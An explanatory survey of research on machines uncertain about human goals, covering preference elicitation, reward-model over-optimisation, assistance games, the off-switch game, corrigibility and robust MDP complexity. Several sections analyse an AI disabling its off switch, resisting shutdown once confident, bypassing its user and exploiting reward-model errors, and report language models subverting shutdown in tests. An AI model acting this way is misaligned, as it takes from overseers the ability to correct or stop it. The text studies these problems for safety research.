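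Suppose the delivery robot has learned only that its owner dislikes crossing the lawn as much as a delay of somewhere between 0 and 20 minutes, and using a side gate as much as a delay of somewhere between 0 and 100 minutes. The rival policy crosses the lawn on 80% of trips, and neither policy uses the gate on more than 1%. Multiplying the width of each range by these percentages gives 16 for the lawn and at most 1 for the gate. The robot therefore asks its owner whether crossing the lawn is at least as bad as a 10-minute delay, even though the range for the gate is five times as wide.

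Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it needed fewer than 100 questions to reduce the maximum regret to zero. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50, though proving this took more questions. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of what the machine did not know about the user's preferences made no difference to the best policy. Always asking about the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

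In another test, the machine had to divide computing resources between two servers. With the regret-based method, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. When the machine chose its questions by worst-case planning instead, it asked about 68% of the pairs and ended up with poorer policies. In the random MDPs, the regret-based method soon did better than worst-case planning even when judged by worst-case value, because its questions were more informative.

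The simulated users always answered correctly, but real people would sometimes make mistakes. People may also confuse the reward for being somewhere with the value of what comes next. If an owner rates the gate highly because of the pleasant path behind it, the robot will count the path's value twice. Regan and Boutilier mention this problem but do not solve it, and suggest asking people to compare whole policies or sequences of events instead.

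### Guarding against the worst utility function

Optimisation researchers have also applied the worst-case criterion to people's tastes. In *preference robust optimisation*, which Armbruster and Delage (2015) proposed in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, the planner collects all the utility functions that fit what the decision maker has said. The planner then chooses the decision z that maximises

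the minimum of E[u(profit from z)] over all utility functions u in the set

In the example of the shop with uncertain demand, low, medium and high demand are equally likely. An order of 50 units earns 300 at any demand level. An order of 100 earns 100 if demand is low and 600 otherwise, and an order of 150 earns −100, 400 or 900 at low, medium or high demand. The owner's utility is set at 0 for losing 100 and 1 for earning 900. The table gives the lowest possible expected utility of each order as the planner learns more about the owner's preferences.

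| Order | More profit is never worse | The owner also dislikes risk | The owner also prefers a sure 300 to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.40 | **0.70** |
| 100 | 0 | **0.53** | 0.68 |
| 150 | **0.33** | 0.50 | 0.58 |

At first, the planner must allow for an owner who cares only about earning 900, so it orders 150, the only order that can earn that much. If the owner dislikes risk, each extra unit of profit adds no more utility than the one before. The lowest utility function of this kind is a straight line, so the planner maximises average profit and orders 100. The planner then offers the owner a choice between 300 for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of earning 900 and a 30% chance of losing 100. The owner prefers the 300, which must therefore have a utility of at least 0.7, and the best order falls to 50.

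A method designed to be cautious thus begins by recommending the riskiest order, because it guards against misjudging the owner's preferences, not against low demand. The recommendation also depends on the convention of setting every utility function to 0 at −100 and 1 at 900, since a worst-case comparison needs a reference point.

Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, distinguish ambiguity about beliefs from ambiguity about tastes. Distributionally robust optimisation handles ambiguity about beliefs, such as how likely each level of demand is, while preference robust optimisation handles ambiguity about tastes, such as how much the owner values each level of profit. Both can be ambiguous at once, and *Decision Analysis with Incomplete Utility and Probability Information* addresses this case by letting a decision maker give limits on probabilities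 and state preferences between pairs of possible payoffs.

Liu and colleagues prove that a planner making decisions over several stages can work backwards from the last stage if the worst-case utility function may vary with the events so far. If the same function must apply whatever has happened, a plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best later. This is the rectangularity problem of robust MDPs, with uncertainty about tastes instead of transition probabilities. Tastes do sometimes depend on events, and the paper gives the example of how much people valued wearing a mask in 2020. But if the owner's tastes are steady, using a separate worst case for each course of events makes the planner guard against a combination of preferences the owner could not have.

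### Fewer and better questions

A worst-case planner becomes less cautious as the set of possible utility functions shrinks, so recent work has concentrated on choosing questions that shrink it. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, look for the outcome whose utility is most uncertain. They ask the decision maker to choose between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with the probability of the best outcome set at the middle of the uncertain range.

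The question to the shop's owner follows this recipe if we also assume that an extra unit of profit is never worth more than 2.5 times its average value. Utility is then most uncertain at a profit of 300, where it could be anything from 0.4 to 1. The midpoint is 0.7, so either answer halves the range.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, such questions eventually identify the true utility function. In their numerical tests, these questions narrowed the set of possible functions much faster than randomly chosen ones did. The method needs a limit on how steep the utility function can be, and the main version also assumes that the person dislikes risk.

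Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, make neither assumption. They approximate the utility function with straight segments and describe it by how much it rises along each one. The possible rises form a many-sided region, and each answer cuts off part of it. The algorithm looks for a question that cuts through the region's centre, roughly at right angles to its longest axis. In one simulated example, it made the following progress:

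| Questions | Largest error of the central estimate | Widest range still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.592 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.293 |

After 50 questions the central estimate is already good, but a worst-case planner must still allow for utilities far from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the total amount by which the worst-case function may differ from the central estimate. This limit resembles the budget of uncertainty in robust optimisation, which Melvyn Sim also helped to develop. Both make the planner less cautious but weaken its guarantee.

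Both methods assume that people's choices follow expected utility theory and that their answers contain no mistakes. But people find questions about gambles difficult, and few would be willing to answer a hundred of them. Even after training, a significant share give inconsistent answers.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The methods so far suit problems with a manageable list of outcomes or a single quantity such as profit. Nobody can set limits on the reward of every answer a language model might give. RLHF instead relies on a reward model, usually a neural network, that learns from people's comparisons. The usual formula for predicting their choices comes from work by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

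P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. It is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β fixed at 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer A, a gap of 1.1 means 75%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people preferred A to B in 30 out of 40 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Because the network learns which features of a text go with high scores, it can also score answers that nobody has compared. When developers train the language model on these scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

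The same gap between two answers' scores can have different causes. A gap of 1.1 could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that three quarters of people are sure A is better and the rest are sure B is. The scores also do not show whether the reward model was trained on similar answers.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model can be accurate on almost every answer and still be a bad target. Suppose that it scores ordinary answers perfectly, and that their quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One answer in a thousand contains a trick, such as a confident but invented citation. The reward model gives such an answer 10 points, but its true value is −5. If a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average results are:

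| Answers generated | Chance of picking a trick | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | **1.8** |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

Selecting answers by their reward model score improves them at first, but heavy selection mostly picks answers that the model overrates. Researchers call this *reward over-optimisation*, and it is the optimizer's curse applied to a learned goal. The score keeps rising while the true value falls, so the problem can't be detected from the score alone.

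Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the score it gave kept rising, while the large model's score first rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data generally reduced the problem.

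### Several reward models and pessimistic scores

One response is to train several reward models, for instance from different random starting points, and compare their scores. The group is called an *ensemble*. Suppose that three models score two answers as follows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 8 | 1 | **6.0** | 1 |
| Answer B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | **5** |

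A has the higher average score, but B has the higher worst-case score. If A contains a trick that only model 3 penalises, choosing by the lowest score avoids it. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this pessimistic scoring in an experiment modelled on Gao's. Using it to select the best of many answers practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved the true score by up to 70%.

But the lowest score depends on where each model's zero is set, which is arbitrary. If we add 10 to both of model 3's scores, the lowest scores become 8 for A and 6 for B, so A now has the better worst case. Minimax regret selects B with or without the added constant, because choosing A loses at most 4 points and choosing B loses at most 3.

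Another approach reduces a score in proportion to its uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, has an agent choose the action with the highest value of

μ / [1 + λ(ασ + βτ)]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of five estimates of the action's long-term value, and τ is the standard deviation of the rewards that three annotators give the action. The numbers λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

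This formula also depends on where zero is. Suppose we ignore the annotators and set λ and α to 1. Answer A in the table gets 1.1 and answer B gets 3.6, so B wins. If we subtract 10 from every score, A gets −0.7 and B gets −2.7, so A wins. Dividing a negative number by a larger divisor brings the result closer to zero, so the rule rewards uncertainty about bad options.

Singha tested the method on small grids where a goal was worth 10 points and a trap appeared to be worth 4 but was really harmful. The table gives the number of trap visits in the final evaluation on the smallest grid:

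| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Both discounts | **0** |

Measuring uncertainty helped little until the agent used it to choose actions. On a larger grid with three traps, the agent using the full method visited traps 274 times over the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard algorithm. But its average reward was only 1.2, which suggests that it often failed to reach the goal. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, much better than the −19.8 of ordinary learning but still negative. The paper reports a remaining gap of 3.2 between apparent and true return, but its averages for the two, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

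### When the models make the same mistake

Ensembles help only if their members make different mistakes. Suppose that each model's error has a standard deviation of 2, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of c. For K models, the variance of the average error is

4 × [c + (1 − c)/K]

If the models' errors are independent, adding models can make their average score as accurate as we like. But if each error has a standard deviation of 2 and the correlation between errors is 0.9, the standard deviation of the average error never falls below 1.9, however many models we add. The models' scores typically have a standard deviation of only about 0.6, so the ensemble appears three times as reliable as it is. Taking the lowest score helps little when all the scores are too high.

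Reward models are likely to share errors because developers often train them on the same comparisons and start from the same language model. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the later stage of training. Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes on some answers.

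Singha includes the annotators partly because their disagreement can reveal a problem when the value estimates agree. But the annotators in the experiments were programs. One gave stable and accurate rewards, another made the traps mildly attractive, and the third gave the traps wildly varying rewards, so their disagreement was large at exactly the places the agent needed to avoid. If all three had given a trap the same wrong reward, τ would have been zero there and the annotators would have given the agent no reason to discount it.

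## Does uncertainty about goals make a machine defer to people?

A machine that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to ask, because the answer could improve its decision. When someone reaches for the off switch, that also gives the machine information about what they want. Russell and colleagues have argued that a machine with the right kind of doubt about its goal will therefore not disable the switch. The argument works in a simple model but can fail if the assumptions change slightly.

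### One reward, two players

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function

R(s, a, b; θ)

where s is the state, a is the person's action, b is the machine's action and θ stands for the goal. Only the person knows θ. The machine has a prior over the possible goals, watches what the person does, and tries to make the expected total reward as large as possible, in line with Russell's three principles. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the model to a 2014 paper on "hidden-goal MDPs" and a 2016 paper on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

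The person's actions earn reward and also carry information about the goal. Suppose Ana wants either tea or coffee, each equally likely, and her kitchen robot does not know which. She can fill the kettle, worth 2 points, or get out the cups, worth 1, whichever drink she wants. The robot then fetches tea or coffee, which is worth 4 points if it is the right drink and 0 if not. If Ana ignores the robot, she always fills the kettle and the robot has to guess, so they average 4 points. They do better with a convention that filling the kettle means tea and getting out the cups means coffee. Ana then gives up 1 point when she wants coffee, but she always gets the right drink, and the average rises to 5.5.

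Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't account for such conventions because it assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, so it would treat getting out the cups as a careless mistake. The person and the robot must also share the same convention. If the robot took the kettle to mean coffee and the cups to mean tea, the average would fall to 1.5.

### The off-switch calculation

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, and only the person knows U. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

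Suppose the action is worth +5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1

A person who always chooses correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 5 − 0.4 × e × 5 = 3 − 5e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 4.75 − 5e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 0.05. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only to someone who makes mistakes less often than it would.

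Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad values of U. This advantage requires the person's choice to depend on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

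People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose that, in line with the noisy-choice model, a person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/2)). The person then chooses wrongly 38% of the time when the action is worth 1 or −1, but only 8% of the time when it is worth 5 or −5. That person is reliable enough for the robot that is 60% sure, but not for the one that is 95% sure. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

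σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. More doubt therefore favours waiting, and so does a person who responds to what is at stake.

Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A designer who exaggerates a robot's doubts to make it safe also makes it less useful. Suppose a robot is right 95% of the time but is programmed to assume 60%, and its owner errs 20% of the time. The robot will wait for its owner's decision and earn 3.75 on average, when acting would earn 4.5.

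Asking also takes up people's attention. If that attention is worth 0.3 per request, the robot that is 95% sure will stop asking even a perfect judge, because the answer is worth only 0.25 to it.

### Learning the doubt from data

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 were given, but in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the machine learns them. The paper treats the problem as a *signalling game*, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. The message is a set of the person's choices between pairs of options. The machine uses these choices to compute a posterior over the person's utility function, and then either makes a change, keeps things as they are or leaves the decision to the person.

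The main result matches the earlier one. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a machine that is certain of the person's utility function never does best by deferring. For an uncertain machine, whether deferring is best depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's error rate. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Machines using three different approximations to the posterior made broadly similar decisions to one another, so even rough estimates of uncertainty were useful.

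How researchers collect the choices also affects whether the machine defers. Someone who cares about both speed and safety may be unable to rank two options and, if forced to pick one, may choose differently on different days. The machine will then treat a reasonable person as unreliable and have less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say they cannot compare two options. They note that the usual way of collecting preferences for language models does not allow this.

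### What happens once the machine has learned?

In the calculation above, the more confident the robot becomes, the better a judge the person must be for waiting to be worthwhile. Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by waiting. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that this defeats the purpose of making a machine uncertain about its goal.

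In the article's example, a machine considers three possible goals equally likely and believes that its programmers act on the right one. When it starts to pursue the first goal, it sees the programmers move towards the off switch and concludes that this goal is wrong. If a compromise between the other two goals is worth 4, and the programmers would achieve 6 without the machine, it should let itself be shut down. But if the machine could achieve 10 once it knew the right goal, it might do better to avoid being shut down, watch the programmers until it knows what they want, and then pursue that goal itself.

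In the off-switch game, the robot can learn only from the person's decision, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot could instead disable its switch and run a test that reveals whether the action is good. This plan is worth 3 − c, where c is the payoff lost by running the test, while waiting for the person is worth 3 − 5e, where e is the person's error rate. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot would resist shutdown whenever c was less than 0.5.

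The machine defers because it expects people's behaviour to reflect the right goal, which makes that behaviour evidence about the goal. If a designer made the machine believe that watching people would teach it nothing more, it would lose that reason to defer. If some doubt remains that no evidence can remove, the averaging argument applies, and the machine will act as though it were certain of the mean reward function.

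One reply is that a machine which has learned the true goal *should* stop deferring, because if shutting it down would make things worse by people's own standards, resisting serves them. This is right if the machine's prior includes the true goal and its learning rule leads there. But people want an off switch largely in case one of those assumptions is false. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between Russell's group and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its example is a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is unsure about the colour, but it would make paperclips whatever the colour turned out to be.

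Another reply is that the machine may learn so slowly that it defers for as long as anyone needs it to. Arbital answers that a capable machine can foresee where its learning will lead and act accordingly from the start. The example with the test suggests that the machine needs both this foresight and an easy way to learn without the person's help. A more capable machine would probably have more ways to learn like this.

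### A mistake in the machine's reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A person knows θ and tells the machine what to do. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky plan as 2 + 52θ.

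A faulty machine is uncertain about θ, but it expects at least 2 from the risky plan whatever θ is, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which leads to a loss of 50. This reduces the average by 2.5, more than the game can ever earn. An off switch does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because it still expects to do better by continuing.

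Carey then examines several remedies:

- **Hard-coded shutdown.** The person orders the safe plan, then orders a shutdown if the machine starts the risky one. Working machines earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. If a faulty machine can find a route on which the command never takes effect, however, the loss of 50 returns.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** Every machine now shuts down, including those that work, so the average is 0.
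- **Compensation.** On being shut down, the machine receives exactly what it expected to earn by continuing. The result then depends on trifles. If avoiding the switch is slightly costly, the machine accepts shutdown, but if it can reuse the switch's parts for a tiny gain, it does not.

Any design can contain bugs, including a hard-coded switch. But Carey argues that a hard-coded shutdown depends on one small module that engineers can verify, whereas deference through uncertainty depends on the whole prior and reward function being right. An earlier proposal would detect some errors by having the machine follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them. Carey objects that a machine protected against only some kinds of error can still resist correction when it has another kind.

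### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the robot has no information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows the computer's operating system version. All four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

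| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before it runs the code, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average value is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Users give the same answers as before, but those with version 1.0 now also get the +3 from legacy code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking the user.

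If the assistant could also tell the user which kind of code it has, the user could agree only to the two good combinations, for an average of 2. The paper proves that an assistant never needs to bypass a rational user if it can pass on everything it sees, or if the user already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the user knows, it never needs to ask.

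Between these extremes, giving people more information can make an assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks before running code when the user can see only the first digit. When the user can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking. If it does ask, the user can infer that the code is the other kind, which is disastrous on version 1.0 but useful on 1.1, and the user can now tell these versions apart. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect. In one construction, adding a single message makes an assistant that always asked almost never ask.

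The assistant bypasses people only when doing so gives them a better result on average. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still matter because the payoffs in the model may not express everything people care about. For instance, someone might accept a worse average result in return for keeping control. They leave open how often such cases occur in practice, and their model covers only a single decision at which asking carries no penalty.

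### Putting the shutdown instruction first

In tests, several language models have sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Benavoli and colleagues want a machine that shuts down when told to, does not shut itself down when told to continue, and is otherwise useful. They first consider adding a fixed bonus for obeying. Suppose the bonus is 10 and each remaining task is worth 3. The machine obeys with three tasks left, because resisting would earn only 9, but resists with four left, because that would earn 12. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to make the machine resist. With an infinite bonus, every obedient plan has the same infinite value, so the machine has no reason to prefer good work to bad.

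Their solution is *lexical priority*. The machine first compares plans by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, so no number of completed tasks can outweigh it. The machine compares the plans' other results only if there is a tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by the second letter only if the first is the same. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting shutdown and correction in every problem of a certain class, which includes problems where the machine can tamper with its own reward. It therefore proposes a similar design, in which separate reward functions for safety rank above the one for the task.

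Strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, a robot that ranks "do not kill" above all else could not drive to fetch a coffee, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case, since the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare a safe way to stop, such as having a pilot take over from the autopilot. Even so, a machine that put obedience strictly first would give up any amount of useful work for a one-in-a-million increase in its chance of obeying.

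Their model also begins after the person has given the instruction, so it does not cover a machine that stops anyone from giving one, or a machine that avoids the places where the instruction takes effect, as Carey's hard-coded machine did to bypass its switch. They acknowledge that they do not address decisions over time, and they leave how to build such a system to future work.

### Algorithms for assistance games

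Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a plan for a house. A person sees the plan and starts to build the house. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it cannot see the plan. Each correct change earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

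A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building. In their own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose an action. In the same test, the best version of the standard algorithm built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

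The assistant also needs a realistic model of the person to train with. Simulated people who maximised reward built much faster than real ones and were poor guides to their actions. Those trained to imitate recordings of five players predicted actions well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning worked best, and the researchers used it to compare three kinds of assistant:

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Built by assistant |
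|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | **92.6%** | **179** | **26.0%** |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others itself. This is a mild form of deference that nobody programmed directly. The game had no off switch, so it could not test a stronger form of deference.

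Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and a judge given the task would score the result. This would give the assistant an incentive to ask questions and less incentive to produce work that only looks good. They have not yet tried this, and they did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF.

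AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts, and the assistant sees only that action and responds. A full strategy for the pair specifies what the person does for each goal and how the assistant responds to each action. Even with just ten goals and five possible actions for each player, there are about 30 billion strategies.

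The paper simplifies the search by treating a strategy as a list of paired actions, such as "kettle, then tea" and "cups, then coffee". For each goal, the person picks the best pair on the list. Each new pair adds less to a long list than to a short one, and known algorithms can exploit these diminishing returns. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed strategy would have earned. Halving the shortfall from that 63% level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two sides agree on a code beforehand.

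No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. Particular games may still be much easier. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a learning algorithm designed for the purpose. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the person's goals to change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant's actions.

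## What changes when goal and environment are both uncertain?

Robust MDPs usually assume a known reward function, and inverse reward design assumes a known environment. A delivery robot may not know whether the lawn is wet or whether its owner minds tracks on the grass. A designer can include both uncertainties in one planning problem, but that problem can be much harder to solve than one with either uncertainty alone, and the solution can depend on how the two are related.

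For a worst-case planner, the difficulty depends on what is uncertain and on the shape of the uncertainty set:

| Uncertain | Uncertainty set | Finding the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Finite list | Linear program |
| Transitions | Convex and rectangular | Dynamic programming |
| Transitions | Finite list | NP-hard |
| Both | Separate sets for each state and action | Dynamic programming |
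| Both | Separate sets for transitions, finite list of reward functions | NP-hard |
| Both | Convex and rectangular, with linked rewards and transitions | Can be NP-hard even to evaluate one policy |

### Uncertain rewards alone

Suppose the designer knows the transition probabilities and lists the candidate reward functions r₁, r₂ and so on. As in the averaging argument, a policy's return is linear in the reward: it is the sum of each reward times d(s, a), the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Grand-Clément writes the worst-case problem as

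maximise t subject to t ≤ Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every i

over all the counts d that some policy can produce. Linear equations describe those counts, so this is a linear program. It does not need rectangularity, so the list can express the idea that an owner who dislikes tracks on one part of the lawn dislikes them everywhere.

Instead of a list, a designer may have a best guess at the reward function and a limit α on its total error. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that if the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared errors, a policy's worst-case return is

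(return under the best guess) − α√(Σ d(s, a)²)

The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their visits. Suppose two routes seem worth 10 and 9.8 for a single trip, and α = 1. Always taking the better route guarantees 9. Taking it with probability 0.57, and the other route otherwise, guarantees 9.2, because an error of total size 1 cannot remove a full point from both routes. Mixing would not help with a rectangular set, where each value could fall by 1 independently.

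Linked rewards can also make the best action in a state depend on where the robot might have started. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a delivery to one customer is worth 1 − t, where t is an unknown number between 0 and 1. At a second customer's house, the robot can do nothing or take a gamble worth 2t − 1. If the robot is certain to start at the second house, it should do nothing. If it is equally likely to start at either house, it should take the gamble half the time. This raises its guarantee from 0 to 0.25, because the gamble is worth most when the delivery is worth least.

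### Uncertain transitions

Returns are not linear in the transition probabilities, because the probability of reaching a state three steps away depends on the product of three of them. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when the transition model could be any of a finite list. A computer can still evaluate any given policy quickly by checking it against every model on the list.

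Kitamura and colleagues show that an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can fail to find the best one. This refutes several earlier papers, which had claimed that the method works for very general uncertainty sets. The counterexample has three states, two actions and two transition models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but any small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so the algorithm stays close to it. This can happen when a change that lowers the cost under one model raises it under another. Small improvements do lead to the best policy if only the costs are uncertain and every state is a possible starting point.

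Uncertainty about the goal and the environment can also be hard to handle together even when each is easy to handle alone. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when each state and action has its own set of possible transitions and the true reward function is one of a finite list. The most harmful transitions depend on which reward function is true, so a single worst-case value for each state is no longer enough for planning. The same difficulty makes it NP-hard to decide whether any policy keeps a robot within separate limits on delay, noise and damage under the worst transitions.

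### When reward and probability multiply

Evaluating a fixed policy can also be hard when a reward depends on the next state. For example, if a payment r arrives only when a gate is open, and the gate is open with probability p, the expected reward is p times r, and both are uncertain.

Suppose a probability p and a reward r are both equal to λ, which could be any number from 0 to 1. The possible pairs (p, r) form a straight line segment, which is a convex set. But the expected reward is pr = λ², so at the midpoint it is 0.25 rather than 0.5, the average of its values at the two ends. The pairs of probability and expected reward therefore lie on a curve and do not form a convex set. The usual theory of rectangular robust MDPs needs this set to be convex. Without convexity, a search for the worst case can also stop at a point that is only locally the worst.

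Grand-Clément proves the hardness result with a problem about networks. A *clique* is a group of nodes that are all directly linked to one another, and finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard. The proof turns any network into a decision problem with one step and one action:

1. The adversary chooses the probability xⱼ of moving to each node j.
2. The reward for arriving at node j is minus the total probability of the nodes linked to j.
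3. The expected reward is therefore minus the chance that two nodes, drawn independently with these probabilities, are linked.

If the adversary spreads the probability evenly over a clique of k nodes, two draws are linked unless they pick the same node, so the expected reward is −(1 − 1/k). Motzkin and Straus proved that no distribution gives a lower expected reward than an even spread over the largest clique. A worst-case value of −0.75, for example, means the largest clique has four nodes. A program that could always evaluate the policy quickly could therefore solve the clique problem quickly. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the hardness proof.

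The difficulty disappears if the reward does not depend on the next state and the set is convex and rectangular. Dam and colleagues use such rewards in their tree search, with separate sets for the reward and the transitions of each state and action. The planner can then find the lowest average reward and the worst transitions independently and add the results. However, this assumes that how much the owner dislikes tracks on one patch of grass is unrelated to how much they dislike them on another, or to the weather.

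### What is it worth to observe the reward?

In the usual formulation, a policy can respond to past states and actions but not to past rewards. Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter with an example that has one state and two actions. Suppose a machine serves tea or coffee at every step. The customer likes only one of them, which is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a machine that never learns the customer's reaction can do no better than choose at random. It then guarantees

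0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5

If the machine sees the reward, one attempt reveals which drink the customer likes. It earns 0.5 on average at the first step and 1 at each of the 9 later steps, for a total of 9.5.

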